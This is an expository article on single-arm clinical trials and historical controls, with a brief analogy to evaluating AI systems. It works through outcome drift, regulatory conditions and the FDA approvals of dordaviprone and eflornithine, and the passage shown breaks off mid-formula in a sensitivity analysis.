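# Single-arm trials and historical controls as a model for evaluating AI systems

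## What a single-arm trial leaves out, and the conditions for accepting one

A single-arm trial is a clinical study that gives every participant the treatment being tested, with no comparison group. The usual standard for a new drug is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or a control group. Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) still approve some treatments on single-arm evidence, mostly for rare diseases and cancers. They compare the results with those of other patients, often people treated years earlier. Many claims about artificial intelligence rely on similar comparisons. Someone reports how fast programmers work with an AI system, or how often a driverless car crashes, and compares the figure with one from an earlier time or another place.

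### The missing counterfactual

Suppose a hundred patients take a new drug and forty recover. That figure alone is not enough to show whether the drug worked. If none of the hundred would have recovered without it, the drug cured forty people. If forty would have recovered anyway, it did nothing, and if fifty would have, it did harm. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same patients without the drug, which nobody can observe because they took it.

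Comparing patients with their own earlier condition does not solve the problem. The textbook chapter *Randomized controlled trials* gives an example from the statistician Stephen Senn, in which a trial admits only people whose diastolic blood pressure is above 95 mmHg on the day of entry, and the treatment has no effect. At follow-up their average is 100.6 mmHg, more than 2 mmHg lower than at the start. Blood pressure fluctuates, and some people were admitted because their reading happened to be high that day, so their next reading tends to be closer to their usual level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and in a single-arm trial it looks like a small benefit from the treatment.

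When a trial randomises who gets the drug, the two groups differ only by chance at the start in age, severity and everything else, including characteristics nobody recorded. The same doctors treat both groups over the same months and assess them in the same way. Burger (2025), a statistician speaking at an EMA workshop, described the result as two groups alike in everything except the treatment, "at least at baseline". The control group's recovery rate then estimates the counterfactual, which is the rate the treated group would have had without the drug.

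### Kinds of control

A concurrent control is a comparison group observed over the same period as the treated group. An external control comes from outside the study, either from an earlier time or from another setting. A historical control is an external control from an earlier time. Under the FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), a control group treated elsewhere during the same months is both external and concurrent.

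The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) also accepts broadly agreed knowledge of a disease's natural history (its course without the treatment under test) as a kind of external control, so the comparison doesn't always involve a particular group of patients. If everyone agrees that a certain outcome does not happen by itself, a trial in which many patients have that outcome can do without a comparison group of untreated patients.

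Definitions of "single-arm trial" differ on whether the term covers a study whose protocol includes an external control group from the start. Under the EMA's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials* (2024), such a study may not count as one. Statisticians commonly include such studies, as does *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026), a review of the methods.

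### What the observed difference contains

When the control is external, the difference between the two groups' results is a sum of four things:

observed difference = treatment effect + covariate shift + outcome drift + difference in measurement

Covariate shift is a difference between the groups in measured characteristics that affect the outcome, such as age or tumour size. Outcome drift, as Zhu and colleagues define it, is the difference in untreated outcomes that remains when those characteristics are the same. Better nursing, earlier diagnosis or an unrecorded difference in patients' general health can all produce it. A difference in measurement arises when researchers count success by different rules in the two groups. Some statisticians classify this as outcome drift, but it is worth treating separately because researchers can sometimes correct it by rescoring the old cases under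 the new rules.

The two middle terms have exact forms. Sort patients into types x, for instance mild and severe cases. Let a(x) be the share of type x in the trial and b(x) its share in the old records. Let u(x) be the recovery rate that trial patients of type x would have without the drug, and v(x) the rate among patients of that type in the records. Then

covariate shift = Σ v(x) × [a(x) − b(x)]

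outcome drift = Σ a(x) × [u(x) − v(x)]

and the two together make up the whole gap in untreated recovery between trial and records.

In the earlier example, 40% of the hundred patients recovered. If 20% of the patients in the hospital's old records recovered, the drug seems to have doubled the recovery rate. The two groups have the same mix of cases and doctors judge recovery by the same rule, so covariate shift and measurement difference are both zero. But in a later randomised trial, 32% of the control patients recover, because supportive care has improved since the hospital compiled its records. Drift therefore accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points of difference, and the drug for 8. Doctors have to treat twelve or thirteen patients to gain one extra recovery, rather than the five implied by the comparison with old records.

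A larger trial would not have helped. With a hundred patients, the 95% confidence interval around 40% runs from about 30% to 50%. With ten thousand it runs from 39% to 41%, but comparing that result with the old 20% still doesn't measure the treatment's effect.

### What matching can remove, and what it cannot

Matching deals with covariate shift. Suppose the 20% recovery rate in the records was an average of 30% among mild cases and 10% among severe ones, in equal numbers, while the trial enrolled 80% mild cases. Even with no drug and no drift, the trial's patients should recover at a rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%, so six of the 20 points come from the mix of patients. A statistician can remove them by picking old cases that resemble the new ones, or by giving the old mild cases more weight. The general form of this adjustment in Zhu and colleagues takes the average outcome of the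 controls at each level of the measured characteristics, then averages those figures over the patients in the trial. The adjustment requires that both sources include severity, and that the records contain some patients of every type in the trial.

Fourteen points are left, and they are still a mixture of treatment effect and drift. No further matching will separate them, because drift is by definition what persists after matching. Nor can the trial's own data do it. Drift depends on how today's patients would fare without the drug, and every one of today's patients took it. Going back to the simpler version, with no covariate shift, three quite different states of the world produce the same data:

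| Recovery without the drug among today's patients | Outcome drift | Treatment effect | Data the researchers have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 points | 20 points | 40% against 20% |
| 32% | 12 points | 8 points | 40% against 20% |
| 40% | 20 points | 0 points | 40% against 20% |

In *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) call this hidden bias. They write that the data cannot reveal it without benchmark outcomes, such as those from a concurrent randomised group.

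Researchers can calculate how much drift would overturn the result. Zhu and colleagues describe a simple method, which subtracts an assumed bias δ from the estimate and increases δ until the confidence interval reaches zero. That value of δ is the tipping point. In the example, the estimate is 20 points, with an interval from about 10 to 30 if the old rate is treated as exact, so the tipping point is a little over 10 points. The actual drift was larger, at 12 points. Another check compares trial patients with past patients on an outcome that the drug cannot affect. If they differ on that too, something besides the drug separates the two groups. Both checks are useful, but neither measures the drift. Judging whether 10 points of drift is plausible requires evidence from outside the trial about the disease and its care.

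### The conditions for accepting an external control

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock published an early and much-cited list of requirements for accepting a historical control group. The group had to have received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one as the current controls. It had to come from a recent study with the same entry rules and methods of evaluation, run by the same organisation with largely the same investigators. Its patients had to be comparable in their important characteristics, and there could be no other sign that results would differ. These rules are strict, and Pocock meant them for an easier problem than a single-arm trial, which has no randomised controls. He wanted to add old controls to a smaller group of new randomised ones, which could expose any drift.

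Regulators and the drug industry agree on technical standards through the International Council for Harmonisation, whose guideline E10 addresses the question. The American edition, the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), reserves external controls for treatments with dramatic effects and diseases with a highly predictable course. The FDA's more detailed guidance of February 2023 was still a draft in June 2026, when the FDA listed it as one in its revised draft guidance on effectiveness. Europe is further behind. The EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that there is no specific European guidance on external controls and no standard definition. It schedules a draft for the last quarter of 2026 and adoption by the second quarter of 2027.

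Taken together, these documents ask for seven things.

1. The natural history is well understood and stable. The FDA rules out diseases whose course is poorly understood, and also those whose course is well understood but variable. The EMA makes the same point about diseases that wax and wane by themselves. Stability can fail even when the disease has not changed. If genetic testing now finds a disorder earlier than symptoms used to, patients will live longer after diagnosis than those in the old records did, with or without an effective drug.

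2. The expected effect is large. It has to exceed any plausible sum of the other three terms in the equation. In 2018 an EMA assessor reviewed the plan for a single-arm trial of Kymriah, a cancer treatment made from a patient's own immune cells, which set out to beat a threshold of 15%. According to Zuber (2023), in *External controls*, the assessor found the reason for that figure unclear and replied that the threshold must reflect the "dramatic" effect that alone justifies the design. For the same reason the FDA advises against using external controls to show non-inferiority, the claim that a new treatment is not worse than its comparator by more than a stated margin.

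3. The endpoint, the outcome that the study is designed to measure, is objective, and both sources measure it in the same way. Everyone in a single-arm trial knows that the patient got the new drug, and hope can colour a judgement. The EMA therefore recommends assessors who do not know whether they are looking at a measurement from before or after treatment. Routine medical records are a weak source here, because doctors outside trials scan patients at irregular intervals and often do not measure tumours formally.

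4. The subjects are similar. Researchers can compare age, severity and earlier treatments. The EMA adds that the groups should also share their unknown characteristics, "a requirement that is impossible to verify". Doctors choose whom to invite into a trial and patients choose whether to accept, and nobody fully documents either choice.

5. Follow-up starts from the same index date, or time zero, in both groups. Otherwise one group may get credit for time that its members had to survive in order to be counted at all.

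6. The treatment is defined, and so is the alternative. A result for "the drug" means little if doses varied from clinic to clinic. The EMA wants an equally full description of the imagined untreated condition, including the supportive care that patients would have received.

7. The researchers chose the control before they knew the results. Suppose that five old series of patients exist, with recovery rates of 12%, 18%, 20%, 27% and 33%. A sponsor who already has a trial result of 40% can report a gain of anything from 7 to 28 points by choosing among them. The FDA asks sponsors to fix the control group and the analysis in the protocol before the trial begins, and to list every data source they looked at along the way.

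Most of these conditions limit covariate shift, differences in measurement or the freedom to pick a flattering comparison, and an outsider can check many of them from documents. Conditions 1 and 2 are the main ones that address outcome drift, which a concurrent control group would otherwise account for. If the untreated recovery rate had stayed between 18% and 22% through twenty years of records, a sudden drift of 12 points would be hard to believe. If it had climbed from 10% to 20% in the last decade, another 12 points would be no surprise, and the drug would need a far larger effect to be convincing.

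The two agencies differ in emphasis on how large an effect must be. The EMA asks for an endpoint that "isolates" the treatment effect, meaning an outcome that almost never occurs without effective treatment, such as the cure of hepatitis C, which usually does not clear without intervention. The drug in the earlier example would fail that test because a fifth of untreated patients recover. The FDA leaves more room by asking whether the estimated effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it, and a reviewer could at least argue about whether 20 points is enough. The European test is safer but fits fewer diseases. Yang and colleagues would accept a comparison with outside patients as the main evidence only if a randomised trial was not possible, the comparison's key assumption was fixed in advance and open to some check, the natural history is well characterised, and the effect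 is too large for plausible bias to explain.

The practice is far from rare, although the available counts cover a different category, "real-world evidence", meaning evidence from health records, insurance claims and registries. Yang and colleagues report that it contributed to the proof of effectiveness in five FDA approvals in the fiscal years 2020 to 2022. It appeared, or probably appeared, in about a quarter of the FDA's decisions to widen a drug's approved uses from 2022 to 2024, and in roughly a tenth of European approval reports from 2020 to 2023. These figures include observational studies unrelated to single-arm trials and leave out control groups taken from old trials. It is clearer that the practice is growing than how common it is. At a workshop reported by the EMA (2025), the agency's speaker described a growing number of proposals for external controls in children's medicine,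 and participants broadly agreed that such controls cannot replace randomised evidence.

### Why claims about AI often lack a concurrent control

The reasons in AI are partly practical. A company usually releases a new model to all its customers at about the same time, and people who don't use it differ from those who do in skill, employer and kind of work. Models also change within months, so by the end of a year-long trial, hardly anyone may still use the system it tested. Workers who have come to rely on an assistant may refuse random assignment that could take it away. Some outcomes happen only once. After someone has solved an open mathematical problem, a second group cannot attempt it as an unsolved one. If the concern is that a model would help someone build a weapon, researchers cannot allow the harm to happen in either group. Researchers can still run randomised trials on narrower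 questions, such as whether a tool speeds up a set task, and have done so. For other questions, they compare results with those of an earlier model, human drivers in a separate set of records, or people using the tools of a past year. These are external controls, most of them historical, and condition 1 is usually the hardest to meet because the tools, the users' skills and the tasks all keep changing.

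## A rare brain cancer: approval on tumour shrinkage alone

In August 2025 the FDA approved dordaviprone, a weekly capsule, for a brain cancer that had no approved drug. The main evidence was that tumours shrank in 11 of 50 patients who took it, with no comparison group. Jazz Pharmaceuticals sells the drug as Modeyso, and researchers knew it for years as ONC201.

The cancer is diffuse midline glioma with the H3 K27M mutation. It grows along the middle of the brain and spinal cord, in places such as the thalamus and the brainstem, where surgeons can rarely remove all of it. The mutation changes a histone, a protein that DNA winds around, which disrupts the control of many genes. Radiotherapy holds the tumour back for some months. The FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-disciplinary Review and Evaluation*, the agency's full assessment of the drug, puts median survival at 10 to 15 months from diagnosis, and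 typically 4 to 6 months once the tumour starts growing again. Registry data suggest about 200 new American cases a year, but that may be too low because the tumour has had its own definition only since 2016. The company estimated about 2,000.

### Fifty patients from five studies

Chimerix, which applied for approval and is now part of Jazz, selected its patients from the 434 participants in five American studies. None of the studies was randomised, and two were programmes that give an unapproved drug to patients outside ordinary trials. The FDA accepted the pooling because the disease is so rare, and agreed the selection rules with the company. Patients had to have a measurable tumour that had grown after earlier treatment. They also had to be at least 90 days past radiotherapy, well enough to manage most of their own care, and on steady or falling doses of steroids.

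The FDA (2025) also states in its approval notice that the analysis excluded people with diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma (the form most common in children), tumours that began in the spine, unusual tissue types, or cancer cells in the fluid around the brain. The analysis covered the first fifty patients who met the criteria. One study of adults supplied 29 of them, and only four were under 18.

Reviewers independent of the treating doctors scored the brain scans. They used the 2023 RANO 2.0 rules, which count both the part of a tumour that lights up with a contrast dye and the part that doesn't. A partial response means the tumour's measured area has fallen by at least half, and a minor response means it has fallen by at least a quarter. A later scan has to confirm either one.

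Eight patients had a partial response and three had a minor one. The objective response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank by the required amount, was 22% (95% confidence interval 12% to 36%). The median response lasted 10.3 months (interval 7.3 to 15.2). Eight of the eleven responses lasted at least six months, and three lasted at least a year. One of the patients who responded, a 37-year-old man, went back to work on his cattle farm.

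Chimerix had counted 14 responses, or 28%. The FDA reviewed the scans patient by patient and arrived at the lower figure. For example, its reviewers did not count a patient whose scan looked like a response under one set of rules but whose next five scans showed growth. The rate was 20% under either of the two older scoring systems. Measuring a tumour involves some judgement, but none of these choices brings the rate near zero.

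### Why the claim about shrinkage needs no control group

The FDA did not require a control group because, it said, "spontaneous responses are not observed in this disease setting", meaning that these tumours grow if left untreated. If that is right, two of the terms in the equation for the observed difference are close to zero.

If untreated tumours never shrink, past patients of every type have a response rate of zero, so covariate shift is zero whatever mix of patients the trial enrolled. Outcome drift is then the share of today's patients whose tumours would shrink without the drug. Better nursing and earlier diagnosis can lengthen life, but they do not shrink a glioma. Drift could explain the result only if about a fifth of today's patients had tumours that would shrink without treatment. The same reasoning applies to a mathematical problem that has gone unsolved for decades.

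However, untreated tumours may sometimes shrink even if no one has observed it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to follow about 300 untreated patients and see no responses, which is a lot of patients for a tumour this rare. It is safer to assume that a few untreated tumours do shrink, and to calculate how often chance would then produce eleven responses in fifty patients.

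Suppose that each tumour has the same probability p of shrinking without help, independently of the others. The probability of eleven or more responses is then

P(X ≥ 11) = Σ C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k), summed from k = 11 to 50

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of fifty. Take p = 1%. There are about 37 billion ways to choose eleven patients. The probability that eleven particular tumours all shrink is 0.01^11, or 10^−22, and the probability that the other 39 do not is about 0.68. The product is 2.5 × 10^−12, and the terms for twelve or more responses raise the total to 2.6 × 10^−12.

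| Assumed spontaneous rate | Expected responses in 50 patients | Probability of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | about 1 in 380 billion |
| 2% | 1 | about 1 in 270 million |
| 5% | 2.5 | about 1 in 34,000 |
| 10% | 5 | about 1 in 107 |

Spontaneous responses could produce a high response rate if someone chose which fifty patients to count. At a spontaneous rate of 2%, a pool of 434 patients would contain about nine responders, and a company that chose its own fifty could include all nine and report 18%. Selection rules fixed before the analysis guard against this, but doctors in open studies can see early on how their patients are doing, so the FDA looked beyond the first fifty. The rules were met by 93 participants, and their own doctors had recorded responses in 14 of them, or 15%, under one of the older scoring systems. At a 2% spontaneous rate, 14 or more responses among 93 patients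 would occur about once in 180 million trials, so the choice of the first fifty cannot account for the result.

This arithmetic leaves out measurement errors, which could affect many patients in the same direction. Radiotherapy can make brain tissue swell, so that a tumour seems to grow and then seems to shrink as the swelling subsides. Steroids also reduce swelling. The trial's response rate should therefore be compared with the rate at which the reviewers would record a "response" in patients on no effective drug, which could be higher than the rate of true spontaneous shrinkage.

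Several of the selection rules address this problem. The 90-day gap lets most radiation effects pass, and the median patient was 7.4 months past radiotherapy. The FDA checked earlier scans to confirm that the responders' tumours had been growing before the first dose. Reviewers stopped counting a patient's results once the patient started another cancer treatment.

Participants whose tumours were known to lack the mutation provide a further check. Of these, 24 had taken the recommended dose, and none responded. If errors in reading scans produced false responses at a rate of 22%, the probability of seeing none in 24 patients would be 0.78^24, or about 0.3%. The check is much weaker against smaller errors, since a false-response rate of 10% would still give no responses about 8% of the time. Those patients also had a different kind of tumour. Still, together with the scans and the timing,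 the result makes a strong case that dordaviprone shrinks some tumours with the mutation.

### Why the same patients cannot show longer survival

Chimerix also reported that 57.5% of the fifty patients were alive one year after their first dose, and 37.6% after two years. This looks like a large gain over the historical median survival of 4 to 6 months. The FDA noted the historical figure but did not rely on the comparison, because survival is hard to interpret in a single-arm trial.

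If a trial enrols a larger share of patients with slow-growing rather than fast-growing tumours than the old records contain, its patients will live longer on average even if the drug is useless, as with the mild and severe cases in the earlier example. But if neither kind of tumour ever shrinks on its own, the response rate on a useless drug will be zero whatever the mix of patients.

The fifty patients were not a typical group. They had to be in fairly good condition, and the rules excluded several forms of the disease with a poor outlook. Nearly three-quarters had tumours in the thalamus, where the prognosis tends to be better than for tumours lower in the brain. Survival was measured from the first dose, so the analysis left out anyone who died or became too ill to qualify between the tumour's regrowth and the start of treatment. The median time since diagnosis was already 10.7 months,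 in a disease that kills half of patients within 10 to 15 months. At least one participant had lived for more than eight years since diagnosis.

Care had also changed. Some patients whose tumours grew again stayed on dordaviprone and also received a second course of radiotherapy, or bevacizumab, a drug that acts on a tumour's blood supply. The survival figures would include any extra months from those treatments, although the reviewers had stopped counting tumour responses by then.

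The drug's own studies show how much survival can depend on who is enrolled. The FDA's review includes two further groups, 30 adults and 11 children, who took dordaviprone under broadly similar entry rules. Median survival was 14.8 months in the adults and 8.2 months in the children. The groups are small, but the 6.6-month gap between these two treated groups is longer than the historical median survival of 4 to 6 months.

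All the responders were alive at one year and 86% at two. Comparing them with non-responders requires no outside patients, but it favours responders because a patient has to live long enough to respond, which took a median of 3.6 months and in one case more than 15. Chimerix corrected for this advantage by counting each patient as a non-responder until the response occurred, and still found that response was associated with a 78% lower rate of death. The correction does not account for the possibility that people whose tumours respond had milder disease from the start and would have lived longer even without the drug. The FDA treated the analysis as exploratory.

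For a similar reason, the agency ignored the company's "disease control rate" of 40%, which counts patients whose tumours stayed the same size as well as those whose tumours shrank. Some untreated tumours also stay the same size for a while, so the rate of that outcome without treatment is not close to zero.

Side effects are just as hard to attribute to the drug. About 7% of treated patients developed movement disorders, mostly tremor, which a tumour in the middle of the brain can also cause. For blood clots in the veins, the FDA compared the 3.2% of patients who had them with published rates of up to 20% a year in people with primary brain tumours, and saw no sign of added risk. This is evidence against a large increase, but the two figures cover different lengths of time, and only 35% of the patients took the drug for at least six months.

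### Accelerated approval as a bargain

The FDA approved dordaviprone through accelerated approval, a route it introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious disease and offers something existing treatments do not. The company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a scan or blood test that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to the patient but is not itself a benefit. The company must then verify the benefit in a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails or the company does not carry it out properly. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug.

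Patients get the drug years earlier and accept the risk that it will turn out not to help, while the company can start selling it. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026) reported that more than 600 people had received Modeyso by the end of June 2026, and that second-quarter sales were $48 million.

Showing that a drug shrinks some tumours is easier than showing that it shrinks enough of them to matter. Chimerix had planned for fifty patients because, if 20% responded, the confidence interval would exclude response rates below 10%. The FDA did not agree that this would be enough. At a meeting in May 2020 it declined to name a response rate that would be sufficient, and said it would also consider how long responses lasted and whether symptoms improved. It eventually accepted the pooled analysis as an "adequate and well-controlled" study, the legal standard for proof, with the well-understood course of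 the disease taking the place of a control group. Supporting evidence came from responses in other groups of patients, and from tumour samples in which the drug had restored a chemical mark that the mutation removes from the histone.

Shrinkage can still fail to predict longer life. If 22% of patients respond and each of them gains six months, the average gain over all patients is 1.3 months, and side effects or lost time in the other 78% could cancel it. A tumour may also grow back faster than before. The response rate alone cannot rule out that patients live no longer, because that depends on what happens to untreated patients over the same period.

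### The ACTION trial

The confirmatory trial, ACTION, has the control group that the earlier studies lacked. According to the FDA's review, it began in January 2023, with a plan to enrol 450 patients at more than 145 sites in 17 countries. The trial randomly assigns patients in equal numbers to dordaviprone once a week, dordaviprone twice a week or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know who gets which. The two main endpoints are overall survival and the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Statisticians will analyse survival after 164 deaths, again after 246 and finally after 327. By July 2025 the trial had enrolled 292 patients, 46 of them children.

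There are no efficacy results yet. Jazz Pharmaceuticals expects the interim survival analysis in the first half of 2027, but the timing depends on how quickly deaths accumulate. In early November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jazz Q3 2026* (2026) gave the same window.

ACTION won't settle everything about the approved use. It enrols newly diagnosed patients, while the approval covers people whose tumours have grown after earlier treatment. It also leaves out children with diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma, and the FDA wants further data on them. The approval itself may make a survival benefit harder to detect, because American patients in the placebo group whose tumours grow can now get dordaviprone by prescription. If the drug works, those patients will live longer too, which will narrow the difference in survival between the groups.

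### How often later trials confirm the benefit

Julia Beaver and colleagues at the FDA reviewed the first 25 years of the programme in *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval of Malignant Hematology and Oncology Drugs and Biologics* (2018). Up to May 2017, the agency had granted accelerated approval for 93 uses of cancer drugs. Of these 93 approvals, 81 used response rate as the endpoint and 67 relied on single-arm trials. Companies had verified the benefit for 51 uses (55%), after a median of 3.4 years. The FDA or the companies had withdrawn five (5%), and companies had not yet verified the benefit for the other 37.

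Later figures are less favourable. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, ten (22%) had been removed from the label, and seven (15%) were still undecided. But only 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The gap is partly because the FDA often accepts a delay in tumour growth, another surrogate, as confirmation. Neither study is limited to approvals based on response rate, though these make up most of the first. From these figures alone, one might put dordaviprone's chance of a proven benefit to patients at a little under half.

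In 2020 the FDA gave accelerated approval to another Jazz drug, Zepzelca, for small-cell lung cancer that had come back after chemotherapy, because tumours shrank in 35% of 105 patients in a single-arm trial. In June 2026 a large randomised trial in relapsed patients failed to show longer survival, as RTTNews' *Jazz Pharmaceuticals Phase 3 LAGOON Trial Fails To Meet Primary Endpoint* reports. The control group received older chemotherapy, which also shrinks tumours. So Zepzelca may well shrink tumours, as the first trial showed, without helping these patients live longer than they would on the older drugs.

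## Neuroblastoma: a treated group matched to patients from an earlier trial

In December 2023 the FDA approved eflornithine, a tablet sold as Iwilfin, to reduce the risk of relapse in high-risk neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Everyone in the main study took the drug, and the comparison group came from an earlier trial of a different treatment. Unlike dordaviprone, eflornithine is not expected to shrink tumours, so the company, US WorldMeds, claimed that fewer children relapsed. Many children never relapse even without the drug, so the claim depended on how closely the earlier patients resembled those who took eflornithine.

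Neuroblastoma starts in nerve tissue, usually in or near the adrenal glands. Doctors diagnose 700 to 800 American cases a year, and about half are high-risk. Treatment takes about fifteen months and includes chemotherapy, surgery, a transplant of the child's own stem cells, radiotherapy and finally immunotherapy. Children in remission then stop treatment. Most relapses come within two years, and fewer than 10% of children who relapse are alive five years later. Eflornithine blocks an enzyme that makes polyamines, substances that cells need to grow.

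### The two studies

In Study 3(b), 105 children in their first remission received eflornithine for up to two years at 22 American hospitals. The study enrolled patients from 2012 to 2016. The investigators planned to compare the share of children free of relapse after two years with a 70% benchmark from the ANBL0032 trial.

In 2015 the FDA told the investigators that they needed a randomised trial. By 2018 the results were public and looked good, and the investigators argued that it was too late to randomise. The FDA then asked for the records of individual ANBL0032 patients to replace the single benchmark figure, according to its briefing document for outside advisers (FDA, 2023). The FDA discussed the analysis plan with the company in 2021. So the investigators chose the source of the control before they had results, but the company wrote the rules for selecting and matching patients afterwards.

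The Children's Oncology Group, a network of hospitals, ran the ANBL0032 trial from 2001 to 2015 to test the immunotherapy drug dinutuximab. At first, patients were randomised. In a 2009 interim analysis, 66% of children on immunotherapy were free of relapse at two years, compared with 46% of the others. From then on, every new patient received immunotherapy.

Of the 92 treated children who qualified for the comparison, 87 had themselves been in ANBL0032. They had received immunotherapy under the same protocol as the controls and had scans on the same schedule for the first two years afterwards. Every hospital in Study 3(b) had also taken part in ANBL0032.

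### Building the control group

In *Eflornithine as Postimmunotherapy Maintenance in High-Risk Neuroblastoma*, Oesterheld, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) applied the entry rules of Study 3(b) to the old records.

| Step | Patients removed | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Started immunotherapy in ANBL0032 | | 1,328 |
| Remove those with active disease on biopsy, or new disease in the bone marrow, before immunotherapy | 37 | 1,291 |
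| Remove those without at least a partial response and clear bone marrow after immunotherapy | 328 | 963 |
| Remove those who relapsed or left follow-up within 30 days | 24 | 939 |
| Remove those who went on to Study 3(b) | 87 | 852 |

The first three exclusions removed 389 patients, and 66% of them relapsed or had another event that counted as a failure. Study 3(b) would not have accepted these children. If the analysts had left them in, the drug would have looked much better because the controls would have done much worse.

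The next step was to match the groups on eleven characteristics, including age, stage of disease, response to treatment and the time each phase of treatment took. Exact matching on all of them is impracticable. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 2,048 combinations, more than the number of children available. The analysts used a propensity score instead, which is the probability that a child with given characteristics would be in the treated group:

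e(x) = P(treated | characteristics x)

Among children with a score of 0.2, one in five is in the treated group, whichever combination of characteristics produced that score. Treated and untreated children with the same score therefore have, on average, the same mix of characteristics. The analysts estimated the score from ten of the eleven characteristics and matched each treated child to the three controls with the closest scores. They required an exact match on the eleventh, extra copies of a gene called MYCN, because it predicts relapse best.

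Matching required complete records, and 336 of the 852 controls lacked at least one item. That left 516 controls and 91 treated children. One treated child had a score outside the range of the controls, so the final comparison was between 90 treated children and 270 controls. Before matching, 74% of the controls and 86% of the treated children had been in complete remission after immunotherapy. After matching, the figure for the controls was 87%.

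### The hazard ratios

The main endpoint was event-free survival, the time until a child relapses, gets a second cancer or dies. Overall survival is the time until death from any cause. A hazard is the rate at which events happen among those who have not yet had one. The hazard ratio is the treated group's hazard divided by the controls', so a ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same hazard.

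| | Eflornithine | Matched controls | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse, second cancer or death | 14 of 90 | 79 of 270 | 0.48 (0.27 to 0.85) |
| Death | 7 of 90 | 57 of 270 | 0.32 (0.15 to 0.70) |

If the hazard ratio stays constant over time, the treated group's event-free share equals the controls' share raised to the power of that ratio. After four years 73% of the controls were event-free, so with a hazard ratio of 0.48 the treated group's share should be 0.73^0.48, or 86%. The observed share was 84%.

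Matching changed the results little. Without matching, the hazard ratio for all 92 treated children against all 852 controls was 0.50 (0.29 to 0.84) for event-free survival and 0.38 (0.19 to 0.76) for overall survival. Covariate shift in the recorded characteristics therefore explains little of the result, so the main remaining worry is outcome drift.

The survival figure is harder to interpret. Of the children who had an event, 6 of 14 in the treated group were alive at last follow-up, against 22 of 79 controls. These numbers are small, but some of the difference in deaths may come from better care after relapse, because treatment for relapsed neuroblastoma improved during these years and the treated children had on average finished immunotherapy later.

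### Immortal time

Follow-up started at the end of immunotherapy in both groups. The first dose of eflornithine would be a more natural index date for the treated children, but the controls have no equivalent date. Starting follow-up before the first dose creates immortal time bias. A child who relapsed before that dose could not join Study 3(b), so nobody in the treated group could have an event between the end of immunotherapy and the first dose.

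Suppose the drug does nothing. Of every 100 children who finish immunotherapy, ten relapse in the first four months and another 18 relapse later. If treatment always starts at four months, the treated group contains only children who reached that point without relapsing, and 18 of every 90 relapse, or 20%. Among controls followed from the end of immunotherapy, 28% relapse, so the useless drug seems to prevent more than a quarter of relapses. Dropping the controls who relapsed in the first four months corrects this, because 18 of every 90 remaining controls relapse too.

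In the real study the median wait was 31 days, so the analysts removed controls who had an event in the first 30. But half the treated children waited longer, some up to 123 days, so the FDA repeated the analysis without any control who had an event in the first 123 days. The hazard ratio for event-free survival rose to 0.54. This overcorrects, because most treated children started well before day 123 and their early relapses still counted. Immortal time probably explains only a small part of the effect.

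### Changing the assumptions

The FDA varied several other choices in the same way.

| Analysis | Event-free survival | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| Company's main analysis | 0.48 (0.27 to 0.85) | 0.32 (0.15 to 0.70) |
| First five years of follow-up only | 0.51 (0.29 to 0.91) | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.79) |
| American controls only | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.79) | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.72) |
| Independent reading of treated children's scans | 0.49 (0.27 to 0.89) | 0.30 (0.13 to 0.71) |
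| No controls with events in first 123 days | 0.54 (0.31 to 0.96) | 0.43 (0.19 to 0.96) |
| Controls from the same years only | 0.63 (0.36 to 1.11) | 0.45 (0.21 to 0.98) |
| Several corrections at once | 0.59 (0.28 to 1.27) | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.57) |

The comparison with controls from the same years checks for drift most directly, because it excludes children treated when supportive care may have been worse, and it also weakens the result the most. The FDA called it consistent with the main analysis, and a drug that cut relapses by a third would still be valuable, but the confidence interval now includes the possibility of no effect.

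Oesterheld and colleagues ran their own version and got 0.48 (0.27 to 0.85). They started the period in 2011 rather than March 2012, and used two controls per child because adding a third would have unbalanced the groups. Poor balance may not explain the FDA's higher figure, because the agency also produced higher estimates when it used weighting instead of matching. Weighting the controls to resemble the treated children gave 0.62, and weighting both groups to resemble the combined population gave 0.53. The estimate depends on choices that reasonable statisticians could make differently.

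The FDA's approval notice (2023) gives a range of 0.43 to 0.59 for these additional results on event-free survival. That range leaves out the 0.63, although the notice's range for overall survival includes the 0.45 from the same analysis.

### How large a hidden difference would erase the result

The groups could also differ in ways nobody recorded. Families who sign up for two more years of treatment in a study may have more money and time than other families. Earlier research found that children with this cancer who live in poverty have about 1.9 times the hazard of relapse or death. Neither study recorded household income, and ANBL0032 had no data on several genetic changes in the tumours that worsen the outlook.

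The FDA's statisticians estimated how much such a factor could matter, using a method that Lin, Psaty and Kronmal published in 1998. Suppose the factor multiplies the hazard by Γ, and that a share p₁ of treated children and p₀ of controls have it. Then, approximately,

corrected hazard ratio = observed hazard ratio × [1 + (Γ − 1)p₀] / [1 + (Γ − 1)p₁]

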